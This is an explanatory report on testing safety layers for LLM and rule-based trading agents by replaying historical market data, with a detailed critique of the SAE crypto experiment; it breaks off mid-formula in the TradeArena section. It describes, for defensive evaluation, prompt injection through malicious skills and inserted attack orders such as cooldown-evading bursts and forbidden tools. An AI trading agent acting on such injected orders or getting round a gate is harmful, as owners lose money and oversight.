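# Testing safety controls for trading agents on historical market data

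## How a safety layer is tested on past market data

A trading agent is software that places market orders without a person approving each one. Some follow a fixed formula, while many newer ones ask a large language model what to buy or sell. Either kind can lose money quickly because of a bug, a bad forecast or an instruction that an attacker has inserted into its inputs, and a completed trade is hard to undo. Developers and brokers therefore place a safety layer between the agent and the exchange. This layer caps the size of orders, limits how fast they can follow one another, restricts trading to an allowlist of markets, and includes a kill switch that stops all trading.

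Researchers can test whether a safety layer works by offline replay. They run the agent step by step through recorded market data, with a simulator in place of the exchange, once with the safety layer and once without it. They then compare the losses, the harmful orders that got through and the legitimate orders that the layer stopped. Whether the layer works has become a practical question because brokers have begun to let agents place and cancel orders for customers, as Nandi, Bose and colleagues note in *TradeGauntlet* (2026).

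### From a decision to a filled order

In each cycle, a trading agent reads prices, the state of its account and perhaps some news. It chooses a target position and creates an order to buy or sell a specific quantity, often with a price limit. The exchange fills all of the order, part of it or none. Any fill changes the account's cash and holdings, and the next cycle starts from the updated account.

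Some agents produce only target weights, such as "40% of the account in Bitcoin". *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, warns that a test which calculates results directly from target weights, without simulating the orders in between, leaves out timing, costs and orders that never fill.

The safety layer belongs after the decision and outside the model's own reasoning, so that a manipulated prompt cannot switch it off. Its main part is the gate, which accepts, reduces or rejects each order before it reaches the market. A gate that caps leverage, for instance, replaces the requested leverage with

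$$L_{\text{eff}} = \min(L_{\text{requested}},\ L_{\text{cap}}).$$

Many safety layers also contain a detector, which is a rule or model that raises alerts about orders. It inspects orders afterwards, so it cannot prevent the trade that triggered the alert.

Most of these controls are older than language models. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, describes how they should behave in details that matter when coding them into a simulator. A maximum order size catches accidentally large orders, and the system should refuse any order in an instrument that has no limit set. A maximum position has to count orders still waiting in the market as well as completed trades, since all the waiting orders might fill. A price tolerance rejects orders priced too far from the current market. A message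 throttle limits the number of messages per second, but it should never reject a cancellation, because traders need to cancel orders when something goes wrong. Other controls disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, stop an account from trading with itself, or block orders when the incoming price data look stale.

A kill switch blocks new orders and usually cancels waiting orders, though some versions still allow orders that reduce risk. The FIA regards it as a last resort for when other controls have failed. The trader, broker and exchange may each run their own version of the same control, with different limits.

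### Order books, leverage and perpetual futures

Most modern exchanges match trades through a limit order book, a list of the waiting buy and sell orders at each price. The highest waiting buy price is the best bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A market order trades immediately against the best orders on the other side. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits if nobody will trade at that price. Exchanges typically fill orders with better prices first and, at equal prices, earlier orders first (*KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books*, 2025). A limit order can therefore go unfilled even when earlier orders at the same price trade.

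Larger orders are subject to slippage and market impact. Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected when sending the order and the price at which it filled. Market impact is the price change caused by the trader's own orders. For example, a big market order uses up the best offers, which changes the order book for the traders who come next.

Leverage is the value of a position divided by the trader's own capital. Someone with 10,000 dollars who holds a position worth 30,000 dollars has a leverage of 3, and each 1% move in the price changes the account by 3%. The capital behind the position is its margin. Exchanges require an initial margin to open a position and a lower maintenance margin to keep it open. If the account's equity falls below the maintenance margin, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*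 (2026), maximum leverage on crypto derivatives exchanges typically ranges from 10 to 100.

If the maintenance margin is 5% of the position's current value, an account with 10,000 dollars of capital and a 30,000-dollar position is liquidated after the price falls about 30%. With a 100,000-dollar position, it is liquidated after a fall of just over 5%, which can happen on an ordinary day in crypto markets.

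Several of the replay experiments use perpetual futures, which are leveraged crypto contracts with no expiry date. An ordinary future has to match the price of the underlying asset when it expires. Because a perpetual never expires, the exchange keeps its price near the spot price (the price for immediate purchase) through regular funding payments between traders. When the contract trades above spot, holders of long positions, who profit from a rise, pay holders of short positions, who profit from a fall. This gives the longs a reason to sell, which brings the price down. When the contract trades below spot, the shorts pay the longs. According to *FineFT* (2025), traders make these payments every four or eight hours, depending on the contract. Each payment equals the funding rate times the value of the position, so a rate of 0.01% costs the holder of a 30,000-dollar long position three dollars.

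Exchanges decide on liquidations using a mark price, which is their own estimate of fair value, rather than the last traded price. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that the mark price can drift away from the spot price under stress. Perpetuals were an offshore product for a long time. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, approved the first one for the United States on 29 May 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts*.

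### The replay loop

What a replay can reproduce depends on the recording. Price bars, the cheaper kind, each cover a fixed interval, often 15 minutes, an hour or a day, and give the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the volume traded. They do not show how many orders were waiting at a price, how wide the spread was, or whether the high came before the low. Order-level data record each change in the order book. A regular Nasdaq session produces 26 bars of 15 minutes for each stock, whereas the five stocks that Nandi and colleagues used to calibrate their simulator had between 148,000 and 669,000 book updates each on a single day in 2012.

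With either kind of data the procedure is much the same:

1. The simulator loads the recording and puts everything on one timeline. For perpetual futures it attaches each funding payment to a bar.
2. It shows the agent only what a trader could have known at that moment, meaning completed bars, news already published, and the agent's own cash and positions.
3. The agent returns an order, or nothing.
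4. In one configuration the order passes through the gate. In the other it goes straight on.
5. The simulator fills the order according to a fixed rule.
6. It updates the account for the fill, fees, funding and the change in price, and checks whether the position has to be liquidated.
7. It logs the order the agent asked for and the order it got, then moves to the next time step.

*AStockArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a simple setup of ten Chinese stocks over 82 trading days, with three decision times a day. Thirteen models each managed a simulated million yuan and received the same prices, news and announcements up to each decision. The benchmark's rules capped any one stock at 50% of the account and banned short selling. The benchmark voided any order that broke a rule and filled every other order immediately and in full at the current price.

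Most problems arise in steps 2 and 5. The usual mistake in step 2 is to let in later information, for example by using company accounts that have since been revised. The two steps can also conflict. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that needs the closing price to decide cannot normally trade at that price, because the market has already closed. A careful replay fills the order in the next bar.

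For step 5, Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, uses a rule for price bars that covers the main costs:

$$p_{\text{fill}} = p_{\text{close}}\left(1 \pm \left[\frac{\text{spread}}{2} + s_0 + \kappa\,\frac{q}{V} + \lambda\,\frac{\text{high}-\text{low}}{p_{\text{close}}}\right]\right)$$

The sign is plus for a purchase and minus for a sale. The term $s_0$ is a basic slippage, $q/V$ is the order's share of the bar's volume, and $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly order size and volatility worsen the price. For example, suppose the closing price is 100, the spread is 0.20%, and the basic slippage is 0.02%. The order is for 1% of the bar's volume with $\kappa = 0.15$, and the bar's high and low are 1% apart with $\lambda = 0.1$. The costs from the spread, basic slippage, order size and volatility are then 0.10%, 0.02%, 0.15% and 0.10%, so a buyer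 pays 100.37. By default, the simulator also delays the order by one bar and cancels any part that exceeds 5% of that bar's volume.

Xue ran twelve trading strategies over identical synthetic price paths under six such settings and ranked them by Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its variability. In calm markets, the rankings under near-perfect fills and under the default costs agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). In volatile markets, the correlation fell to 0.21. The test was small, with two assets and twelve decisions per run, and the uncertainty ranges of the two correlations overlap. The result is still relevant to safety layers, because a gate changes how often and how much an agent trades. If the simulated fills are too favorable, the agent that trades more benefits more from the error, and in most experiments that will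 be the agent without the gate. Many studies don't report enough for readers to check for this error. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested an agent's actions in a closed loop, 47 reported transaction costs and 47 stated how orders were executed.

### The paired comparison

The method depends on running the agent with and without the gate on the same market path. If the gated agent traded in March and the ungated one in April, nobody could separate the effect of the gate from the difference between the months. When both trade on the same path, any difference in their results comes from the gate and the agent's reactions to it.

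In a small example, the market returns +2%, −10% and +5% over three steps, and costs are zero. The agent resizes its position at every step to request a leverage of 3, but the gate caps leverage at 1. At each step, an account is multiplied by $1 + L\,r_t$, where $L$ is its leverage and $r_t$ is the market return.

| Step | Market return | Account without gate (3x) | Account with gate (1x) |
|---|---|---|---|
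| Start | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | +2% | 1.060 | 1.020 |
| 2 | −10% | 0.742 | 0.918 |
| 3 | +5% | 0.853 | 0.964 |

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in account value from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. With $E_t$ for the account value at time $t$,

$$\text{MDD} = \max_t\left(1 - \frac{E_t}{\max_{s \le t} E_s}\right).$$

Without the gate, the account falls from 1.06 to 0.742, a drawdown of 30%. With the gate, it falls from 1.02 to 0.918, a drawdown of 10%.

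The paired difference is the result with the gate minus the result without it on the same path $i$, for whatever measure $M$ the researchers have chosen:

$$d_i = M_i^{\text{gate}} - M_i^{\text{no gate}}$$

In this example, the paired difference is +0.111 for the final account value and −20 percentage points for drawdown. If the middle return is +10% instead of −10%, the ungated account ends at 1.585 and the gated one at 1.178, so the paired difference in account value becomes −0.407. The gate cut the position to a third in both cases. Because any cut in exposure appears to help on a falling path and hurt on a rising one, a single stretch of history provides little evidence of how well a gate chooses which orders to cut.

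Researchers therefore average $d_i$ over many paths. Pairing makes that average more precise, because

$$\text{Var}(M^{\text{gate}} - M^{\text{no gate}}) = \text{Var}(M^{\text{gate}}) + \text{Var}(M^{\text{no gate}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(M^{\text{gate}}, M^{\text{no gate}}),$$

and two accounts that live through the same market usually rise and fall together, which makes the last term large. The number of independent observations is the number of paths. A year of 15-minute bars contains thousands of steps, but they all belong to one history, and neighbouring steps resemble each other. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, accordingly counts each simulated market as one observation in a stress test over 120 of them.

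A language model does not always produce the same order from the same input. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but often wrong, while the most capable models were between 50% and 96% repeatable. Some of the difference between two runs may therefore be due to chance in the model. Saved replies allow an exact rerun of one configuration, but they are not enough for comparing configurations, because once the gate changes an order, the agent's account changes too, and the model receives a new input for which there is no saved reply. Running each configuration several times on each path gives an estimate of how much of the difference is noise.

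### Measuring losses, attacks and wrongly stopped orders

Drawdown depends on the order in which gains and losses arrive. A long slide of small losses can produce a deep drawdown without one bad day. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, picks out sudden losses instead. It is the average return in the worst 5% or 1% of periods. Sort the $T$ returns of the account from worst to best, $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(T)}$, and let $k$ be 5% or 1% of $T$. Then

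$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{(j)}.$$

With 10,000 periods, the 1% CVaR is the average over the 100 worst. Papers often call this CVaR at the 99% level. CVaR over 15-minute periods will be much smaller than CVaR over days, so the two are not comparable.

Neither measure shows whether the gate stops an attack. For that, researchers insert harmful order attempts into the replay, such as a request for far too much leverage or an order on a forbidden market, and count:

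$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful attempts that get past the safety layer}}{\text{harmful attempts inserted}}$$

$$\text{false block rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate orders that the safety layer stops}}{\text{legitimate orders sent}}$$

If 50 of 200 inserted attack attempts get through the gate, the attack success rate is 25%. If the gate stops 20 of 1,000 legitimate orders, the false block rate is 2%. A report has to give both rates, because a gate that rejects every order has an attack success rate of zero and no drawdown, but a false block rate of 100%.

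Both rates depend on how someone defines a harmful order. In *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) define it as any order that violates a written policy of caps, permitted tools and forbidden account states. This makes the labels reproducible, but an order that follows the policy can still be ruinous.

Orders that the gate reduces are harder to classify. Borjigin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the executed order breaks the policy, so a harmful request cut to a permitted size counts as a failed attack. A legitimate order cut in the same way does not count as a false block unless the researchers adopt a stricter definition. A gate can therefore have a false block rate of zero while shrinking most of what its owner wanted to trade. The size of the cuts, or the return given up on rising paths, is a better measure of this effect.

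### What makes replay attractive, and what it assumes

Replay puts no money at risk, and researchers can run an agent through the same crash as often as they like. It is also cheap. Nandi and colleagues, who used a simulated market rather than recorded data, ran 1,680 sessions with two commercial language models for $18.60. Most importantly, replay lets researchers test the same day with and without the gate. A live account goes through each day only once, so its owner never learns what would have happened under the other choice.

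These advantages depend on five assumptions. The simulator's rule has to fill orders roughly as the exchange would have, in a panic as well as on a quiet day. The recorded prices have to be the ones that would have occurred with the agent in the market, even though a rule like the one above charges the agent for its impact and then continues with the old prices. The inserted attacks have to resemble those of real attackers, who may watch how the controls respond and adapt. The model must not have memorised the test period from its training data, and Xu and colleagues stress that showing it only dated inputs does not establish this. The safety layer used in live trading has to be the one that was tested, with the same settings, and the agent must have no way to send orders around it.

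## A safety layer for crypto trading tested on three months of Binance data

In March 2026, Borjigin and colleagues used a paired replay to test their own safety layer, Survivability-Aware Execution (SAE). On three months of Bitcoin and Ether perpetual futures data, SAE cut the maximum drawdown from 46% to 3% without blocking any legitimate orders. The main uncertainty is whether it stopped the right orders or simply made the agent trade much less.

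The lead authors work for True Trading, which Kirui (2025), in *NAGA Founder Ben Bilski Launches “AI-Native” Decentralized Exchange on Solana*, describes as a crypto exchange with a trainable AI engine. Two of the authors, Ben Bilski and Igor Stadnyk, are on the team at True Labs, an exchange developer that announced a $10 million seed investment, according to Finance Magnates' *Former NAGA CEO Leads $10M True Labs Seed for AI Crypto Trading*. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that agents can trade safely.

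### How SAE decides on an order

Borjigin and colleagues designed SAE for agents like OpenClaw, which lets a language model operate tools on its owner's computer. Owners extend these agents with skills, packages they install from public marketplaces. A malicious skill or injected text can change what the agent orders. They therefore assume that any order may be wrong or hostile, and place SAE at the last point before the exchange, where it can check every order.

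The strategy sends a request specifying the contract, direction, leverage, size and acceptable slippage. SAE combines this with information about the account (equity, drawdown, positions, margin), the market (volatility, funding rate, liquidity) and how much to trust the order's source. It then returns one of three decisions. "Allow" passes the order on, "limit" passes on a smaller or slower version, and "block" rejects it or permits only trades that reduce the position. Each decision includes the caps that applied and a reason for the log.

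In the paper's example, a strategy submits an order to buy Bitcoin futures with a leverage of 5, half of the available size and a slippage tolerance of 0.80%. The market is in an extreme state, and the order comes from a skill of doubtful origin. SAE returns "limit", which lowers the leverage to 1, the size to 20% of the default and the tolerance to 0.30%, and imposes a 120-second wait before the next order. If position size is leverage times the share of the account used, the order shrinks from 2.5 times the account to 0.2 times, a factor of 12.5.

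The caps come from a budget, which is a list of limits on leverage, order size, order rate, slippage and holding time:

$$B = B_0 \cdot g(\text{market}) \cdot h(\text{account}) \cdot q(\text{trust})$$

$B_0$ holds the default limits, and the other factors tighten them when conditions are bad. The market factor $g$ depends on volatility, funding and a rough measure of liquidity. SAE sorts the market into calm, volatile and extreme states, with default leverage caps of 3, 2 and 1. The account factor $h$ tightens the limits when margin runs low or the drawdown grows. The trust factor $q$ uses scores for the active skill's origin and the damage it could do, along with an alert for suspected injection. Binance's records contain no such scores, so the experimenters had to supply them. A separate model uses the last 200 trades to estimate the probability that the trader is escalating risk. By default,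 SAE limits orders when that probability reaches 0.50 and blocks them at 0.70.

In the paper's worked example, the default leverage is 3, the market factor is one third and the trust factor is one half. Their product is 0.5, but in practice SAE does not set leverage below 1. The market factor alone already lowers leverage to 1, so the trust factor changes nothing. The trust factor does reduce order size. A market factor of 0.5 halves the default size, and a trust factor of 0.4 then reduces it to 20% of the default.

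How often the tightest cap applied depends on whether SAE calculates returns as fractions or percentages. It measures volatility as the square root of the sum of squared log returns over the last 60 bars, or 15 hours. The default thresholds are 1.0 for the volatile state and 2.0 for the extreme state. If returns are fractions, the market would have to move by about 13% in every bar to reach even the volatile state. If they are percentages, moves of 0.26% per bar are enough for the extreme state, and the tightest cap, 1, would apply much of the time.

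Once SAE has a budget, it replaces the requested order with the nearest order that fits:

$$a^{\text{eff}} = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}(B)} D(a, a^{\text{req}})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(B)$ is the set of all orders within the budget, and $D$ measures how far an order is from the one requested. This step is called projection. When only leverage exceeds the budget, projection reduces to the leverage cap described earlier. SAE then checks the number of orders in the last minute and the waiting period since the last order, called the cooldown. If either check fails, it sends nothing.

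The default cooldowns are 60 seconds in a volatile market and 120 seconds in an extreme one. The replay moved in 15-minute steps, so either cooldown would end before the next step. The cooldowns could matter only if several orders fell within one bar or if tuning had lengthened them.

Borjigin and colleagues also derive a simple bound on losses. If the loss $\ell$ grows by at most $K$ for each unit of exposure, and SAE keeps the exposure $e$ within the budget, then

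$$\ell(e) - \ell(0) \le K\,\lVert e \rVert \le K B.$$

A smaller position has a smaller worst-case loss. This is true under any cap, including one that ignores the market, the account and the source of the order, so it is not a reason to prefer SAE to a cruder limit.

A record of live agents gives better support for the market factor. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,400 perpetual futures positions, mostly from paper accounts at live prices, into six groups by market volatility. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. The median return fell from −0.11% in the least volatile group to −0.98% in the most volatile. Telling agents to calculate how far they were from liquidation did not make them take smaller positions, and Barton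 and colleagues concluded that the remedy had to act on the orders themselves, as a cap that tightens with volatility does.

### The delegation gap

Borjigin and colleagues define the delegation gap as the difference between what an owner means to let an agent do with an account and what the agent actually does. To measure it, they write the owner's intentions as a policy with four parts. One part lists the permitted tools, exchanges, contracts and accounts. Another caps leverage, size, order rate, slippage and holding time. The other two contain conditions, such as extreme volatility or low margin, under which the caps tighten or the agent may only reduce its positions.

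A program can then label every action as inside or outside the policy, without anyone judging the agent's motives. The gap rate measures how often the agent executes actions outside the policy. The gap loss is a proxy for the losses these actions cause. SAE enforces limits set by the same policy.

### Five versions of the same account

The replay used official Binance data for the two contracts from 1 September to 1 December 2025, in 15-minute bars with funding payments merged in. The simulator charged fees, made slippage depend on order size and checked each position for liquidation. A strategy with lookback windows and thresholds generated the orders, and the authors name no language model. The result therefore applies to a gate in front of a conventional trading program. It does not show how a language model would react if a gate kept cutting its orders, for instance whether it would request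 larger ones.

Among the strategy's own orders the researchers inserted attack attempts of five kinds:

- requests for more leverage, size, slippage or speed than the policy allowed
- bursts of orders meant to get around the cooldown
- use of forbidden tools, exchanges or contracts
- new risk when the policy allowed only reductions
- rapid switching between long and short positions

The experiment compared five versions. One had no safety layer. Another had conventional fixed limits: a leverage cap, a maximum position, a stop-loss (which closes a position after a set loss) and an order-rate limit. The other three used SAE. The first of these had only the budget, the second added cooldowns, and the third was the full layer, which also included the trust factor and further policy checks.

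An agent with no safety layer may be easy to beat, but it is a realistic baseline because such systems exist. In October 2026, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined agents that trade options, including those offered by brokers. Of the 22 systems able to place orders, only 10 enforced a limit outside the model before the order went out. Fixed limits are still the more useful comparison for a broker, because a broker that already has them needs to know what SAE would add.

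The results below combine both contracts, and CVaR is per 15-minute bar.

| Version | Maximum drawdown | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% | Attack success | False blocks | Gap rate | Gap loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.464 | −0.136% | −0.403% | 1.000 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.647 |
| Fixed limits | 0.118 | −0.023% | −0.056% | 0.885 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.119 |
| Budget | 0.033 | −0.005% | −0.010% | 0.760 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
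| Budget and cooldown | 0.036 | −0.006% | −0.010% | 0.759 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Full layer | 0.032 | −0.005% | −0.010% | 0.728 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.019 |

Fixed limits alone achieve 80% of the full layer's reduction in drawdown and 88% of its reduction in the 1% CVaR. Losses differ very little among the three forms of SAE. The authors write that the two simpler forms had the best risk profile and that the full layer was slightly worse, but in their table the full layer has the smallest drawdown and 5% CVaR. Adding the cooldown made almost no difference, as one would expect if it rarely took effect with 15-minute steps.

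The full layer reduced the gap loss by a factor of 34 but the gap rate by only a fifth, from 0.059 to 0.047. Actions outside the policy were almost as common as before but did far less damage. Smaller positions could explain this, as could a layer that stopped only the most harmful actions.

Borjigin and colleagues ran three statistical tests comparing no layer with the full layer. They estimated the mean return per bar with a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive bars because neighbouring returns resemble each other. The 95% intervals were $-9.85 \times 10^{-5}$ to $-5.01 \times 10^{-5}$ without a layer and $-2.27 \times 10^{-5}$ to $-1.71 \times 10^{-5}$ with it, and they do not overlap. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two accounts bar by bar, gave a p-value of 0.0113. A test on the attack success rates gave a p-value of $1.76 \times 10^{-8}$.

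The Wilcoxon test is the weakest of these because it assumes that the bars are independent. With thousands of pairs, a p-value of about 0.01 corresponds to a very small shift in the typical bar. All the tests use data from a single three-month period. None covers drawdown or CVaR, where the differences are largest, and none compares SAE with the fixed limits.

### Did the account simply trade less?

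Both intervals for the mean return lie entirely below zero, so the strategy lost money on average with and without the layer. Trading a losing strategy less reduces the losses. A gate that shrank every order to almost nothing would therefore have done better than all five versions on drawdown and CVaR, with no false blocks.

SAE is meant to limit large losses, not to raise returns. True AI Labs' *SAE Policy Guard* (2026), an installable version of the gate, gives its aim as fewer extreme losses and liquidations. An owner can also achieve that by putting less money into the account, so SAE's added complexity is justified only if it reduces large losses by more than a plain cut in position size would.

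Borjigin and colleagues do not report the exposure of any version, so the table cannot settle this. The missing comparison is an agent without SAE whose positions are all smaller by the same factor, chosen so that its average exposure equals that of the agent with SAE. With $e_t$ for exposure at time $t$, the factor is

$$c = \frac{\sum_t |e_t^{\text{SAE}}|}{\sum_t |e_t^{\text{no layer}}|}.$$

If SAE cut average exposure to a tenth, for example, the researchers would run the unprotected agent again with positions a tenth as large. Any remaining difference in results would come from which positions SAE cut and when.

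Suppose again that the market returns +2%, −10% and +5% and that costs are zero. The three accounts below all have an average leverage of 2.33.

| Account | Leverage in each step | Final value | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that cuts before the fall | 3, 1, 3 | 1.097 | 10% |
| Constant leverage | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 0.896 | 23% |
| Gate that cuts at the wrong time | 1, 3, 3 | 0.821 | 30% |

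The constant account is a fairer baseline than an agent that always uses a leverage of 3, which ends at 0.853 with a drawdown of 30%. Compared with the constant account, good timing added 20 percentage points of account value and bad timing did harm. Compared with the leverage-3 agent, the well-timed gate looks excellent and the badly timed one merely unhelpful.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, made a similar comparison using stocks. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, traded nine stocks and index funds during the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. In some runs, its prompt contained four risk rules, including a cap per stock, a stop-loss and at least 30% cash in uncertain markets. In others, the prompt only told it to keep 30% or 50% of the account in cash at all times.

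For each point of stock holdings given up, the plain cash rules reduced the maximum drawdown by at least as much as the four more elaborate risk rules did. The four risk rules lowered the share of the account in stocks by 28 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 8. The 30% cash rule lowered them by 37 and 13 points, and the 50% rule by 50 and 18. Both kinds of rule helped in 2022 and cost money in the rebound of 2020. Wang split up the change in return and attributed a loss of 2.2 points to the timing of the four rules.

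In this experiment, a rule that reduces risk only in bad markets was no better than one that always reduces it. However, each rule was tested in only six pairs of runs. The rules were also instructions to the model, so a gate that enforces its limits on crypto orders could do better. Wang recommends reporting exposure with every return.

### What the ratios suggest

Even without exposure figures, a reader can check whether a uniform cut in position sizes would produce the numbers in the table. If every position and its costs shrink by the same factor, so do each return, the mean return and CVaR. Drawdown also shrinks by that factor if it is measured on summed returns, as Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014) prove in *Drawdown*. If gains and losses compound, drawdown shrinks only approximately in proportion, but the approximation improves as drawdowns get smaller.

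Uniform scaling alone does not explain the table's figures for no layer and the full layer. Using the midpoints of the intervals, the full layer cut the mean loss per bar by a factor of 3.7, drawdown by a factor of 15 and the 1% CVaR by a factor of 39. Scaling the unprotected account down to match the full layer's mean loss would have given a drawdown of about 15% and a 1% CVaR of about −0.11%, against the reported 3% and −0.010%. The full layer reduced large losses much more than ordinary ones, as its designers intended.

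The inserted attacks may be one reason. They ran in the same replay as the strategy's own trades, so both affected the unprotected account. Borjigin and colleagues interpret the drop in the gap loss to mean that trades outside the policy no longer dominated the losses, which implies that they did in the account without a layer. If so, the 46% drawdown depends heavily on how many attacks the researchers inserted and how large they made them. A replay without attacks would show how much SAE protects an agent from its own strategy.

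Moving from the fixed limits to the full layer reduces drawdown by a factor of 3.7, the 5% CVaR by 4.9 and the 1% CVaR by 5.5. These ratios are similar enough that cutting every position by the same proportion would nearly reproduce them. An account with the fixed limits and all its positions reduced to a fifth would have a 5% CVaR of −0.0047% and a 1% CVaR of −0.0112%, compared with −0.0048% and −0.0102% for the full layer. Its drawdown would be about 2.5%, lower than the full layer's 3.2%.

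This means that the reported losses give little reason to prefer SAE's changing budget to a tighter fixed cap, though it does not prove that SAE only traded a fifth as much. SAE reduced losses more than one particular set of conventional controls, the fixed-limits version, but the authors did not match that version's average exposure to SAE's. A fixed cap with the same average exposure as SAE would have been a much stronger baseline.

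### A loss too large for the drawdown

The mean returns also raise a problem of a different kind. Borjigin and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it needs only their published figures. The period from 1 September to 1 December has 91 days. Each day has 96 bars of 15 minutes, which makes 8,736 bars. The middle of the interval for the full layer is a loss of $1.99 \times 10^{-5}$ per bar. Over the whole period, this compounds to

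$$(1 - 1.99 \times 10^{-5})^{8736} \approx 0.84,$$

or a loss of about 16%. Even the most favourable end of the interval gives a loss of about 14%.

The reported maximum drawdown is 3.2%, but an account that ends 16% below its starting value must have had a drawdown of at least 16%, because the starting value counts as an earlier peak. The reported drawdown can be right only if the mean loss per bar was at most $0.37 \times 10^{-5}$, less than a fifth of the reported midpoint. The figures for the account without a layer are consistent. Its mean loss compounds to about 48%, close to its drawdown of 46%, and the uncertainty in the mean easily covers the difference.

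The paper does not resolve the discrepancy. If the drawdown is wrong, the main result is wrong too. If the mean return is wrong, much of the evidence against uniform scaling disappears, because the mean loss shrank least. The remaining evidence would be the difference between the factors for drawdown and CVaR, which is much smaller. The logged equity curve would probably resolve the discrepancy and is worth publishing, along with the exposure at each step.

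### Why most attacks still got through

The full layer let through 73% of the inserted attacks. This seems strange because no order can bypass the gate, and especially because the gate's limits come from the same policy that defines an attack.

Borjigin and colleagues say that SAE usually caught requests above the caps and requests for forbidden tools. The attacks that succeeded were mostly attempts near the boundary between two market states, or requests formally within the policy but harmful in context. In these ambiguous cases, the gate reduced orders more often than it blocked them. This seems to conflict with their definition of a successful attack, which excludes orders within the policy and orders the gate cut to a permitted size. The results table gives one combined rate for all five kinds of attack, so readers cannot see which kinds SAE stopped.

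The number of attacks was also small. The authors' p-value makes it possible to work out roughly how many there were. For two groups of $n$ attempts with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average rate $\bar{p}$, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}.$$

A p-value of $1.76 \times 10^{-8}$ for rates of 1.00 and 0.728 corresponds to a $z$ of about 5.6, which implies about 100 attempts in each version. The margin of error around the full layer's 73% is then about 9 percentage points in either direction. The difference from the version without a layer is far too large to be chance, though that version was certain to have a rate of 100%, since every inserted attempt broke the policy and nothing blocked it. The difference from the fixed limits is probably real as well. But the rates for the three forms of SAE (76.0%, 75.9% and 72.8%) are too close to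 tell apart, so this test gives no clear evidence that the trust factor, the part of SAE designed specifically for agents with untrusted skills, stops more attacks.

The high attack success rate is partly due to how the authors chose the settings. A program tried random changes to SAE's parameters, ran a full replay for each and kept the best configuration so far. The published command allows up to 15 batches of 20 candidates, or 300 replays. The program accepted any configuration with a false block rate of at most 20% and an attack success rate of at most 80%. All three forms of SAE ended up just below the 80% limit. A search that limited attack success to 30% might have found a configuration that stopped far more attacks but perhaps blocked some legitimate orders. The reported run therefore gives only one point on the trade-off between the two rates.

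The authors also don't make clear whether they tuned and tested on separate dates. The heading of their section on the search mentions walk-forward selection, which normally means choosing settings on earlier data and testing them on later data. But the procedure they describe scores each candidate on a full replay, and the only dates they give are the three months of the reported test. If the search used the same months, the results partly measure how well the settings fit those months. The fixed limits would need an equally long search for the comparison to be fair.

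The same policy is used for both enforcement and labelling, so a mistake in it affects the gate and the score in the same way. The false block rate is also affected, because it covers only orders that the policy allows. In an extreme case, the overlap can determine a score in advance, as Nandi and colleagues prove for a gate and a detector with related thresholds. Independent labels, such as judgements from traders who have not seen the policy, would avoid this.

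Xia and colleagues ask that claims about risk controls come with the meaning and priority of each control, the assumptions about execution and costs, and the logs. The SAE paper provides much of what another team would need to repeat the work, including the formulas, default settings and search commands. Borjigin and colleagues also recommend publishing the tuned parameters and data checksums. Another team could use these materials to add the account with equal exposure and the replay without attacks.

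The authors acknowledge that their simulator only approximates fees, margin rules and market impact, which differ between exchanges and change over time. This may matter a great deal, because the simulator liquidated no position in any version, even though the test window included the October crypto crash. In Barton and colleagues' record, by comparison, 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation. The inserted attacks followed fixed generators, while a real attacker could probe the gate, learn its limits and switch to another tool or exchange. The trust scores may also be noisy or go out of date. The authors want tests on more contracts and more kinds of market, with several random seeds and with uncertainty ranges for the reductions in drawdown and CVaR.

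## TradeArena: the same risk gate in different markets and years

Borjigin and colleagues tested SAE in a single three-month window, so their result may depend on how the market moved in those months. Xue tested a simpler gate on 120 synthetic markets and five years of real prices. On the real prices, the gate made the maximum drawdown much smaller in some periods and slightly larger in others. Further runs with language models give some evidence of how an agent reacts when a gate keeps cutting its orders.

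### The gate and the simulator

The tests ran in TradeArena, an open-source program that simulates trading and sends no real orders. Its built-in strategy scores each asset from price momentum and from macroeconomic and news signals. It converts the score into a target weight for that asset. The gate edits these weights before the program turns them into orders. If $w_i$ is the requested weight of asset $i$, $c$ the cap on one position and $G$ the cap on all positions together, the approved weight is

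$$w_i^{\text{approved}} = w_i' \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{G}{\sum_j |w_j'|}\right), \qquad w_i' = \max(-c,\ \min(c,\ w_i)).$$

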